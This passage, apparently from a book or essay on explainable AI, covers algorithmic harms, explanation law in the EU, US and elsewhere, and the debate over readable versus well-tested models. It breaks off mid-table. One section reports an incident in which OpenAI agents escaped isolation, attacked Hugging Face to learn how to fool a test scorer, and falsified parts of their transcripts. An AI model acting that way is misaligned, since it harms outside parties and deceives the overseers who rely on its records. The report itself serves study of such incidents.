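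An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so the developers changed the weights of the training examples. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications with problems. The city abandoned the model. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on.

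Readability did not make Smart Check accurate or fair. Officials discovered its failures by counting how often it flagged people wrongly, which they could have done with an opaque model too. Amsterdam avoided large-scale harm because it ran a trial before relying on the model and accepted the result. To stop Robodebt, the officials in charge had to accept that it was wrong, but nobody needed an explanation of a neural network.

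### The attack on Hugging Face

The most complex system among these cases was a group of OpenAI agents that, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine what the agents had done and the reasoning they had written down while doing it. The researchers therefore had more evidence than Loomis or the Dutch parents did.

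Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of an error in the test, many had tasks with no legitimate solution. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the reason agents gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing specific answers was a less common aim. The agents' written reasoning also showed that agents had joined in while recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

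Wijk and colleagues had much less evidence about deeper causes. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced agents that would behave this way. The researchers could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Some activity was missing from the records, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The records were also far too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them and did not always catch the agents' mistakes. One of the models involved in the attack did much of this analysis, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

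An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its actions. Even if the reasoning were accurate in every line, it would explain why the agents attacked but not why training had made them willing to. This is the problem of learning opacity from the first chapter. METR had already urged companies to trace such behaviour back to its origins in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

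Complexity is more plausibly a cause here than in the other cases. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling agents to attack another company, and nobody could have found one by reading the model's parameters. But the test rewarded a passing score on impossible tasks, and the barriers between the agents failed. Better tests and barriers might have prevented the attack without making the model easier to understand.

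### How much harm opacity explains

The table gives a rough judgement of how much would have changed if every model had been readable and its owner had published it from the start.

| Case | Main cause of harm | Likely effect of a published, readable model |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secrecy, and use in sentencing | Defendants could have corrected wrong scores; the racial gap would have remained |
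| Epic sepsis model | Shortcut and too little outside testing | Experts might have noticed the antibiotic input sooner |
| Care-management score | Wrong target | Critics might have noticed the use of cost sooner |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Institution | Parents could have challenged the use of nationality, but not the repayment rule |
| nH Predict | Unproven; allegedly the institution | Patients could have disputed the forecast |
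| Robodebt | Institution | None, since the rule was already simple |
| Hugging Face attack | Complexity and a faulty test | OpenAI might have foreseen the behaviour |

On this evidence, complexity explains a small part of the harm, and secrecy explains more. Both did more to delay the discovery of mistakes, or to stop people from contesting them, than to cause them. Even the delay often had another cause. Australians could show that their debts were wrong, but the government kept collecting for years. The researchers who exposed flaws in the sepsis model and the care-management score did so by comparing predictions with patient outcomes, so access to those outcomes was more useful to them than access to the formula.

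These cases are less informative about large neural networks, because COMPAS and the sepsis model were simple formulas and could hardly show what harm complexity does. The selection of cases is also biased, because people are more likely to expose a mistake they can explain in a sentence, such as using cost to measure illness. The X-ray networks in the previous chapter looked excellent until researchers tested them on images from other hospitals. If a bank or hospital used a network with a similar fault and never ran such a test, the people it harmed might not know that anything had gone wrong.

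## Who demands explanations, and what the law requires

Any of the people in these cases might ask for "an explanation", but an answer that satisfied one would be of little use to the others. Glenn Rodríguez wanted to know how much one wrong answer had added to his COMPAS score. Hospital staff had to decide whether to believe a sepsis alert, and the plaintiffs against UnitedHealth want to establish who stopped paying for their care.

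### What people use explanations for

| Purpose | Who asks | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|
| To contest a decision | The person affected, lawyers, appeal bodies | That person's data and how they led to the result, in enough detail to expose a wrong entry or an unlawful criterion |
| To change one's prospects | The person affected | A change within that person's power that would have altered the result |
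| To assign blame | Victims, courts, inquiries | Who chose the target, the threshold and the use of the score, and what they knew |
| To find faults | Developers, auditors, regulators | What the model relies on across many cases |
| To decide when to rely on a system | Doctors, judges, loan officers | Signs that this particular output is likely to be right or wrong |

The refused borrower from the first chapter might want an explanation for either of the first two purposes. If the bank has confused her with somebody else and she never opened three credit cards, she needs to see the number 3 in her file. If the number is right and she wants to apply again next year, she needs to know what would have got her the loan. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example of the second purpose in *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*,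 in which a bank tells a mortgage applicant that six lines of credit instead of four, and eighteen months without a late payment, would have led to approval.

His colleague Rayid Ghani says explanations can expose faults. For example, if a model that predicts patients' outcomes depended heavily on the day of the week they entered hospital, either the model or the hospital would need investigating. Ghani thinks explanations matter most when people can't check the output themselves. They can see that a program has labelled a cat as a dog, but they can't confirm a forecast of long-term unemployment by looking at the jobseeker. Both he and Lipton doubt, however, that explaining single outputs can reveal whether a model is biased, which requires comparing many people's results.

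Assigning blame requires little knowledge of the model's arithmetic, and the plaintiffs against UnitedHealth may win without seeing nH Predict's source code.

### From MYCIN to DARPA

Doctors asked for explanations long before legislators did. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules. When the program prompted a doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. In a 1981 survey by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice near the top of what they wanted from such programs.

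MYCIN's explanations were faithful, because they showed the rules that had produced the advice, but they were shallow. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, pointed out in 1983 that one rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The drug can permanently discolour growing teeth, but the program didn't include this reason. A doctor with a gravely ill seven-year-old would need to know it to judge whether to break the rule. The loan formula likewise penalises new cards without including the reason.

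Neural networks had no rules to display. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began a four-year programme on explainable AI, in which university and company teams built explanation methods and tested them on users. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their outputs, but that explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of reading an explanation could also make them do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for anyone deciding when to rely on a system. But the programme mainly studied people who use AI, so its findings are weak evidence about what would help someone an AI system has turned down.

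### An argument from consent

Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge, also of Carnegie Mellon, argue from informed consent that companies owe people explanations whether or not the law requires them. A surgeon can tell a patient roughly what will happen in an operation, but a company can't do the same for a customer who gives it her data, because it doesn't yet know what patterns its models will find or how it will use them. Her consent is therefore incomplete, and she gives it trusting the company to treat her properly later. Kim and Routledge conclude that the company owes her an explanation afterwards, because without one she had no good reason for that trust. According to *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*, they want consumers to be able to demand reasons for decisions that appear biased, and to learn how a company's models work before choosing which company to use.

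Opponents reply that companies would do more good by monitoring their models' results for bias and correcting them than by explaining each decision. Routledge agrees that monitoring is good practice but rejects it as a substitute for explanation. An applicant who is refused a loan and asks why a similar person got one will not be satisfied to hear that the company makes adjustments as it goes.

The opponents are right that monitoring can find faults, since comparing results exposed the flaws in the care-management score and Smart Check. But monitoring would not have helped Rodríguez, whose problem was one wrong answer on one form. The argument from consent covers only people who chose to deal with a company. Prisoners and benefit claimants have little choice about handing over their data, so their claim to an explanation has to rest on something else, such as the right to a fair hearing.

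### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person may ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

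In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. The phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Legislators had removed it from the binding articles. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 as requiring only a general description of how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is hardly meaningful unless people can use it to exercise their other rights. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that most people harmed by an algorithm wanted somebody to act, and that outside audits might help them more than explanations would.

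The word "solely" left another gap. A credit agency could claim that it only calculated a score and made no decision, while the lender that made the decision might not know how the agency had calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

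The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. When she asked for the reasons, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

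A second Austrian court then appointed an expert, who thought the woman should receive her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", but it did not adopt the expert's list. It reasoned that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed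 the result, but left the Austrian court to decide.

This settles the dispute against Wachter and colleagues under current law. But the court's suggestion doesn't fully fit its reasoning. Knowing what would have changed the result is most useful to someone who wants a better result next time. It helps someone contest a decision if it happens to reveal an objectionable factor, such as her address, but it may omit other factors she would have had good grounds to challenge.

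### The AI Act and its delay

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Whoever uses the system, such as a bank, must provide them. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated.

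Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU passed an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The final text delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Council of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general starting date is unchanged.

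However, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. One could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until those rules apply, so Article 86 has nothing to cover before December 2027. One could also argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have named the article if they had wanted to delay it. Their stated reasons for the delay, such as missing technical standards, have little to do with telling an applicant why a bank turned her down.

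Another clause makes the second argument less useful in practice. Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems in use before the delayed date of 2 December 2027 from all of the Act except its outright prohibitions, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt every private lender whose scoring system was in use before that date, and a lender that never changed its system much might never have to comply. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 for now.

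The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may matter more for consumer loans. It covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision, and member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. It entitles the applicant to a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review. Article 86 would add little where the directive applies, because that article operates only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

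### Rules elsewhere

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons, including the main ones. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so it avoids the European difficulty of establishing whether a decision was "solely" automated.

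In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, issued a circular warning lenders that an algorithm too complex to understand did not excuse them from this duty. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders not to pick a reason from a standard form if it was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders' duties don't depend on either circular, because the regulation and its official commentary already require specific and actual reasons.

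South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Operators must plan how to explain a result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible. That qualification could excuse a lender whose model nobody can explain, whereas the EU's Court of Justice rejected complexity as an excuse. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

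California will require businesses to comply with new privacy regulations on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. People who have faced a significant decision, such as one about a job or a home, will be able to ask for a plain explanation of the system's logic and how the business used its output. Lending decisions count as significant, but the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold because a federal law already covers it.

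### One refused loan

The refused borrower had an income of $40,000, spent half of it on debts and had opened three new cards. The bank's formula gave her a 45% chance of repaying, and the bank lends only above 60%. Regulation B's commentary accepts several methods of choosing the main reasons for a refusal, including comparing each part of her score with the average for applicants who only just qualified. Suppose those applicants averaged $44,000 in income, 55% of income spent on debts and 1.5 new cards.

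| Factor | Her points | Average points of those who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +3.20 | +3.52 | −0.32 |
| Debt share | −1.50 | −1.65 | +0.15 |
| New cards | −0.90 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The main reasons are her new cards and her income. In the United States, the bank could satisfy the rule by writing "number of recently opened credit cards" and "income". The commentary does not require the bank to explain how or why either counted against her.

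A list of feature scores, like the column of her points, would be inadequate. Debt share has the largest negative number in that column, although she did better on debt than the people who just qualified. The bank has to choose a sensible comparison and then name the reasons in words. The comparison takes a few subtractions with this formula, but for a neural network the bank would need a separate method to estimate how much each input contributed, and different methods can produce different lists.

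If the same woman applied to a bank in Vienna that left the decision to the formula, she could ask for more. The bank would have to give her the data it used, which would reveal any mistake about the cards, and explain in simple terms how it used the data. It could tell her that it estimates the chance of repayment from income, debts and new cards, that her estimated chance was too low, and that she would have qualified with no new cards or with an income of about 47,600. The column of points alone would probably not meet the requirement here either, because few applicants could interpret it, but it might well do so with those sentences added.

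### Trade secrets, and what lenders need not explain

A European company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's interests against the company's. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, describes this requirement. It means an independent body can check the formula even if the applicant never sees it. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. In the United States the conflict seldom arises, because a lender can name its main reasons without revealing its model's weights. California's regulations let businesses leave trade secrets out of their answers.

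None of these rights to an explanation requires a lender to use a readable model, show that new cards cause people to default, or promise that an applicant who follows its explanation will get the loan next time. The bank may have retrained its model by then. The EU and American rules require true reasons but don't prescribe a test for whether an explanation matches what the model did. A bank that uses a neural network could send thousands of applicants a clear and specific reason that played little part in their refusals, and both the bank and the applicants might miss the error.

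## Readable models or well-tested ones for high-stakes decisions

A bank that used only models its staff could read would be much less likely to give false reasons for its decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should use such models for high-stakes decisions. Her opponents would also allow opaque models that have done well in tests, much as doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Much of the dispute depends on how much less accurate readable models are, and on whether explanations improve people's decisions.

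### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may not describe how the model produces them. For example, age and criminal record are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce most outputs of a model that uses age and criminal record but not race.

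The claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong for explanations of single decisions. For example, it is exactly true that the refused borrower would have got the loan without her new cards, even though this explanation leaves out most of the formula. But somebody has to check such statements, and the methods for explaining neural networks often fail these checks.

Rudin's next premise is that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of method did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants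 had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

Readable models take more skill and computing time to build, but Rudin considers this minor when a mistake could keep someone in prison. Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. If officials get 1% of answers wrong, about three-quarters of COMPAS's 137-question forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of three-question forms.

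She therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. The ban would not apply if the opaque model were even slightly better, and people mostly argue about that case. The reporting rule would at least show how much more accurate the opaque model is.

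### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's records from Broward County to train very short models. One of them predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
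3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a yes, and a 40-year-old with three prior offences gets a no. A program called CORELS chose this list, which looks like a rule of thumb, from a huge number of alternatives. With about 122 possible conditions, there were more than 200 million ways to choose four and put them in order. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each rule, here half a percentage point.

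CORELS doesn't have to try every list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error rate of 33.5%, for a total of 35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5% of all the people in the data, its total will be at least 35.5 whatever rules follow. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that no list built from the conditions it was given has a lower total on the training data.

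The researchers tested the method ten times, each time training on nine-tenths of 6,907 records and testing on the rest. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of rearrest. This difference is much smaller than the variation from one test to another. Since 46% of the people faced a new charge, always predicting no new charge would have been right 54% of the time.

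The rule lists match COMPAS's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that readable models can match complex ones, because COMPAS is probably a fairly simple formula that its owner keeps secret. Stronger evidence is that random forests, which are opaque, were no more accurate than the rule lists on the same data. The rule lists also have about the same racial gap in wrong predictions as COMPAS. Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A reader of the rule list can see how age and criminal record produce the gap.

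### Why a simple model often exists

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman named an effect after it in 2001, because many different models often describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f that satisfies

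L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model of the type under consideration, and θ is the extra error that people are willing to accept.

Suppose a bank sorts 1,000 past borrowers into ten income bands of 100 people each. A model assigns "lend" or "refuse" to each band, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible models.

| Income band | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
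| Repaid, out of 100 in each band | 10 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 49 | 90 |
| Most accurate model | refuse | lend | refuse | lend | refuse | lend |
| Simple cut-off | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend |

The most accurate model makes 256 errors, and the simple cut-off makes 260. If the bank accepts up to ten more errors (one percentage point), the Rashomon set contains sixteen models, one for each way of treating the four middle bands. Five of them are single cut-offs. The small differences between the middle bands may also be due to chance, so a cut-off could do just as well on new applicants.

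Now suppose that chance plays no part in repayment, so everyone in bands 4, 6 and 8 to 10 repays and nobody else does. The complicated model makes no errors and the cut-off makes 200. The Rashomon set now contains only the complicated model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this difference to explain why complex networks dominate work with images and language but have brought little improvement on many tables of data. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, but two people with the same records may behave differently.

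Semenova and colleagues proved that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists if the Rashomon set is large enough and simple functions can closely approximate the complicated ones. In all 52 public data sets they examined, allowing more complicated models reduced the training error at first and then made little further difference. People can seldom measure a Rashomon set directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different learning methods on the data as a rough check. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worthwhile. The search can still be very hard, even when such a model exists.

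Each of the 400 people in the middle bands would get a loan under some of the sixteen models in the Rashomon set and a refusal under others, and the records give hardly any reason to prefer one model over another. A refused applicant could read the cut-off, confirm that the bank had applied it correctly, and still reasonably call it arbitrary.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, if you paired a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the patient who died the higher risk in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, the type of formula the bank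 uses. A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The team asked the doctors about the pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on the project, the doctors thought it was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so asthmatic patients usually went straight into hospital, and often into intensive care. This treatment worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than the others.

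A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept such patients alive. In Pearl's terms, the hospital needed to know the effect of an intervention, and the rule described only an association. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they didn't know what else the networks might have learned. For instance, the networks might have treated pregnant women as low-risk if they too had received extra care. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients because anyone could change its asthma parameter by hand.

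Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients. It gives each patient a score:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. The curve for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 for those over 85. Asthma lowered the score again, and the team could fix this by deleting the term or making it positive. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason.

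The case shows that reading a model can reveal a dangerous mistake, but the researchers may not have needed a readable model to find this one. They could have changed the asthma entry in some patients' records and checked whether a neural network's estimate fell. With only 46 inputs, they could have tested all of them this way in an afternoon. Reading the rules helped because nobody had thought to ask about asthma. It also helped that the asthma rule was implausible, since the doctors might have accepted a false rule that sounded sensible.

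### The case for tested reliability

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from the pneumonia story. He pointed out that the model was right about who would die under the usual care, and that the error was using it to decide who needed care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, since he calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. London would allow each system only for the specific tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy.

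London argues that medicine already relies on treatments that doctors can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returned, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that when people understand the causes poorly, good test results are a better reason for trust than an explanation. On this view, some patients would die if doctors chose a less accurate model because it was simple.

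Kristina Lång and colleagues ran the kind of trial that London asks for, and reported their first results in 2023. They randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a commercial neural network sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Screening with the network detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The researchers could measure this without needing to understand the network. The results don't prove that it saved lives, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness.

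Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, argued in "Against Interpretability" (2020) that people want readable models as a means to other goals, such as safety or preventing discrimination, and that other methods may achieve those goals better. Her argument holds for finding faults like the bias in the care-management score, but not for cases like that of Glenn Rodríguez, who had to contest his own score.

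Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, objects to requiring explanations at all. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes his example of a handwritten number, which both people and neural networks can recognise without being able to explain how. In 2020 he asked whether cancer patients should be forbidden to choose an AI surgeon that couldn't explain itself but cured 90% of patients over a human surgeon who cured 80%. The example assumes the 90% cure rate, which would be the hardest part for a hospital to establish. It also includes no readable machine with the same cure rate, so Rudin's proposed ban would permit the AI surgeon, and she and Hinton may not disagree on this case.

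### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) generalize Hinton's point in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because people overestimate how well they can understand one another. Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues support the claim about overestimation. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the team thinks people wrongly believe they understand how other humans make decisions.

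Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent. Hill replies that people are worried by the kind of opacity these systems have. A tired judge may be harsh for reasons she doesn't recognise, but other people know about tiredness and can allow for it. They have no such experience with a network that diagnoses pneumonia partly from lettering on the X-ray. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms, but only in certain situations.

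Scale is another reason for treating them differently. A judge's prejudice affects the people in her court, whereas a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores. A model is also easier to test than a judge. A researcher can run it again with one entry changed, but can't ask a judge to sentence the same defendant twice with no memory of the first time. So the comparison with people gives little support to a general demand for readable machines, but it does support requiring more testing of machines than of people.

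### What tests can miss

London wants developers to test a system on data from several places, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. Supporters of this approach usually also want whoever sells or uses a faulty system to be liable for the harm. Liability would answer one of Rudin's complaints, that companies profit from risk scores without suffering when a score is wrong.

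The main weakness of relying on tests is that they show how a model performs only under the conditions tested. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which labelled images from mobile machines. The network could have been much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment. A dangerous mistake can even raise a model's test score. Caruana points out that a pneumonia model scores higher if it predicts that asthma lowers risk, because the test records come from hospitals that gave asthmatics extra care.

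Testing can also miss errors that affect small groups. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients. If one in 500 were pregnant, it would include about nine pregnant women, and a model could be wrong about all nine while losing only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Testers can check such a group separately, but only if they think of it, and they would learn little from nine cases.

London can reply that a trial with real decisions would expose the asthma problem, whereas reading a model doesn't reveal whether a pattern will hold in another hospital. This is right, but the trial would expose the problem by sending asthmatics home and tracking what happened to them. Reading the model first is safer and takes fewer resources. Monitoring also works only if somebody learns the outcomes. A hospital soon finds out whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused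 would have repaid.

In practice, much of the testing doesn't happen. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of 521 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, 226 had no published clinical validation and only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. An argument for opaque models that depends on thorough testing doesn't justify using an untested one.

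### How much accuracy readability costs

Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set of records on hospital readmission within 30 days. The table shows the share of patient pairs, one with the bad outcome and one without, in which each model ranked the patient with the bad outcome as higher risk.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
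|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| Additive curves with pairs | Yes | 85.8% | 78.3% |
| Random forest | No | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Boosted trees | No | 84.9% | 78.4% |

The additive model did as well as the opaque ones, but logistic regression was about three points behind the best methods on the second task. Whether a readable model can match the opaque ones therefore depends on which readable model people try. Calling the additive model readable is also an overstatement for the larger task, which had thousands of inputs, since nobody can keep thousands of curves in mind.

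In a broader comparison in 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model and seven other common methods on 20 data tables. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque methods for tables are improving. That year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned tree methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled the scores on each table so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0, which can make a tiny advantage look large. Even so, Rudin's claim that neural networks can't make progress on noisy tables now looks too strong.

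The gap is much wider for text. In 2013 Richard Socher and colleagues tested a simple word-counting method on sentences from film reviews, and it correctly labelled about 82% of them as positive or negative. Five years later, Google's language model BERT reached about 95% on the same task. Word counts miss much of what a phrase like "not as bad as I feared" means. Nobody has a readable model that can follow a long medical history the way a large language model does.

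For images, Rudin and her colleagues have tried to make the networks themselves more readable. Their bird classifier compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see which two heads it matched but not why. This makes the classifier less fully readable than a rule list.

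### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens two goals: ensuring that models work in new settings and helping doctors make good decisions with them. The pneumonia case concerns the first goal, because specialists examined the model before anyone used it. Several experiments have tested the second.

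In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula's inputs and weights, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the inputs and weights of a two-input formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted participants from the odd layout.

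This result counts against readable models as well as after-the-fact explanations. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the participants were ordinary people recruited online. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged some cases without help and others with advice from an AI model, and the researchers deliberately biased some of the models. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image that highlighted the areas behind the model's answer.

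| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without help |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
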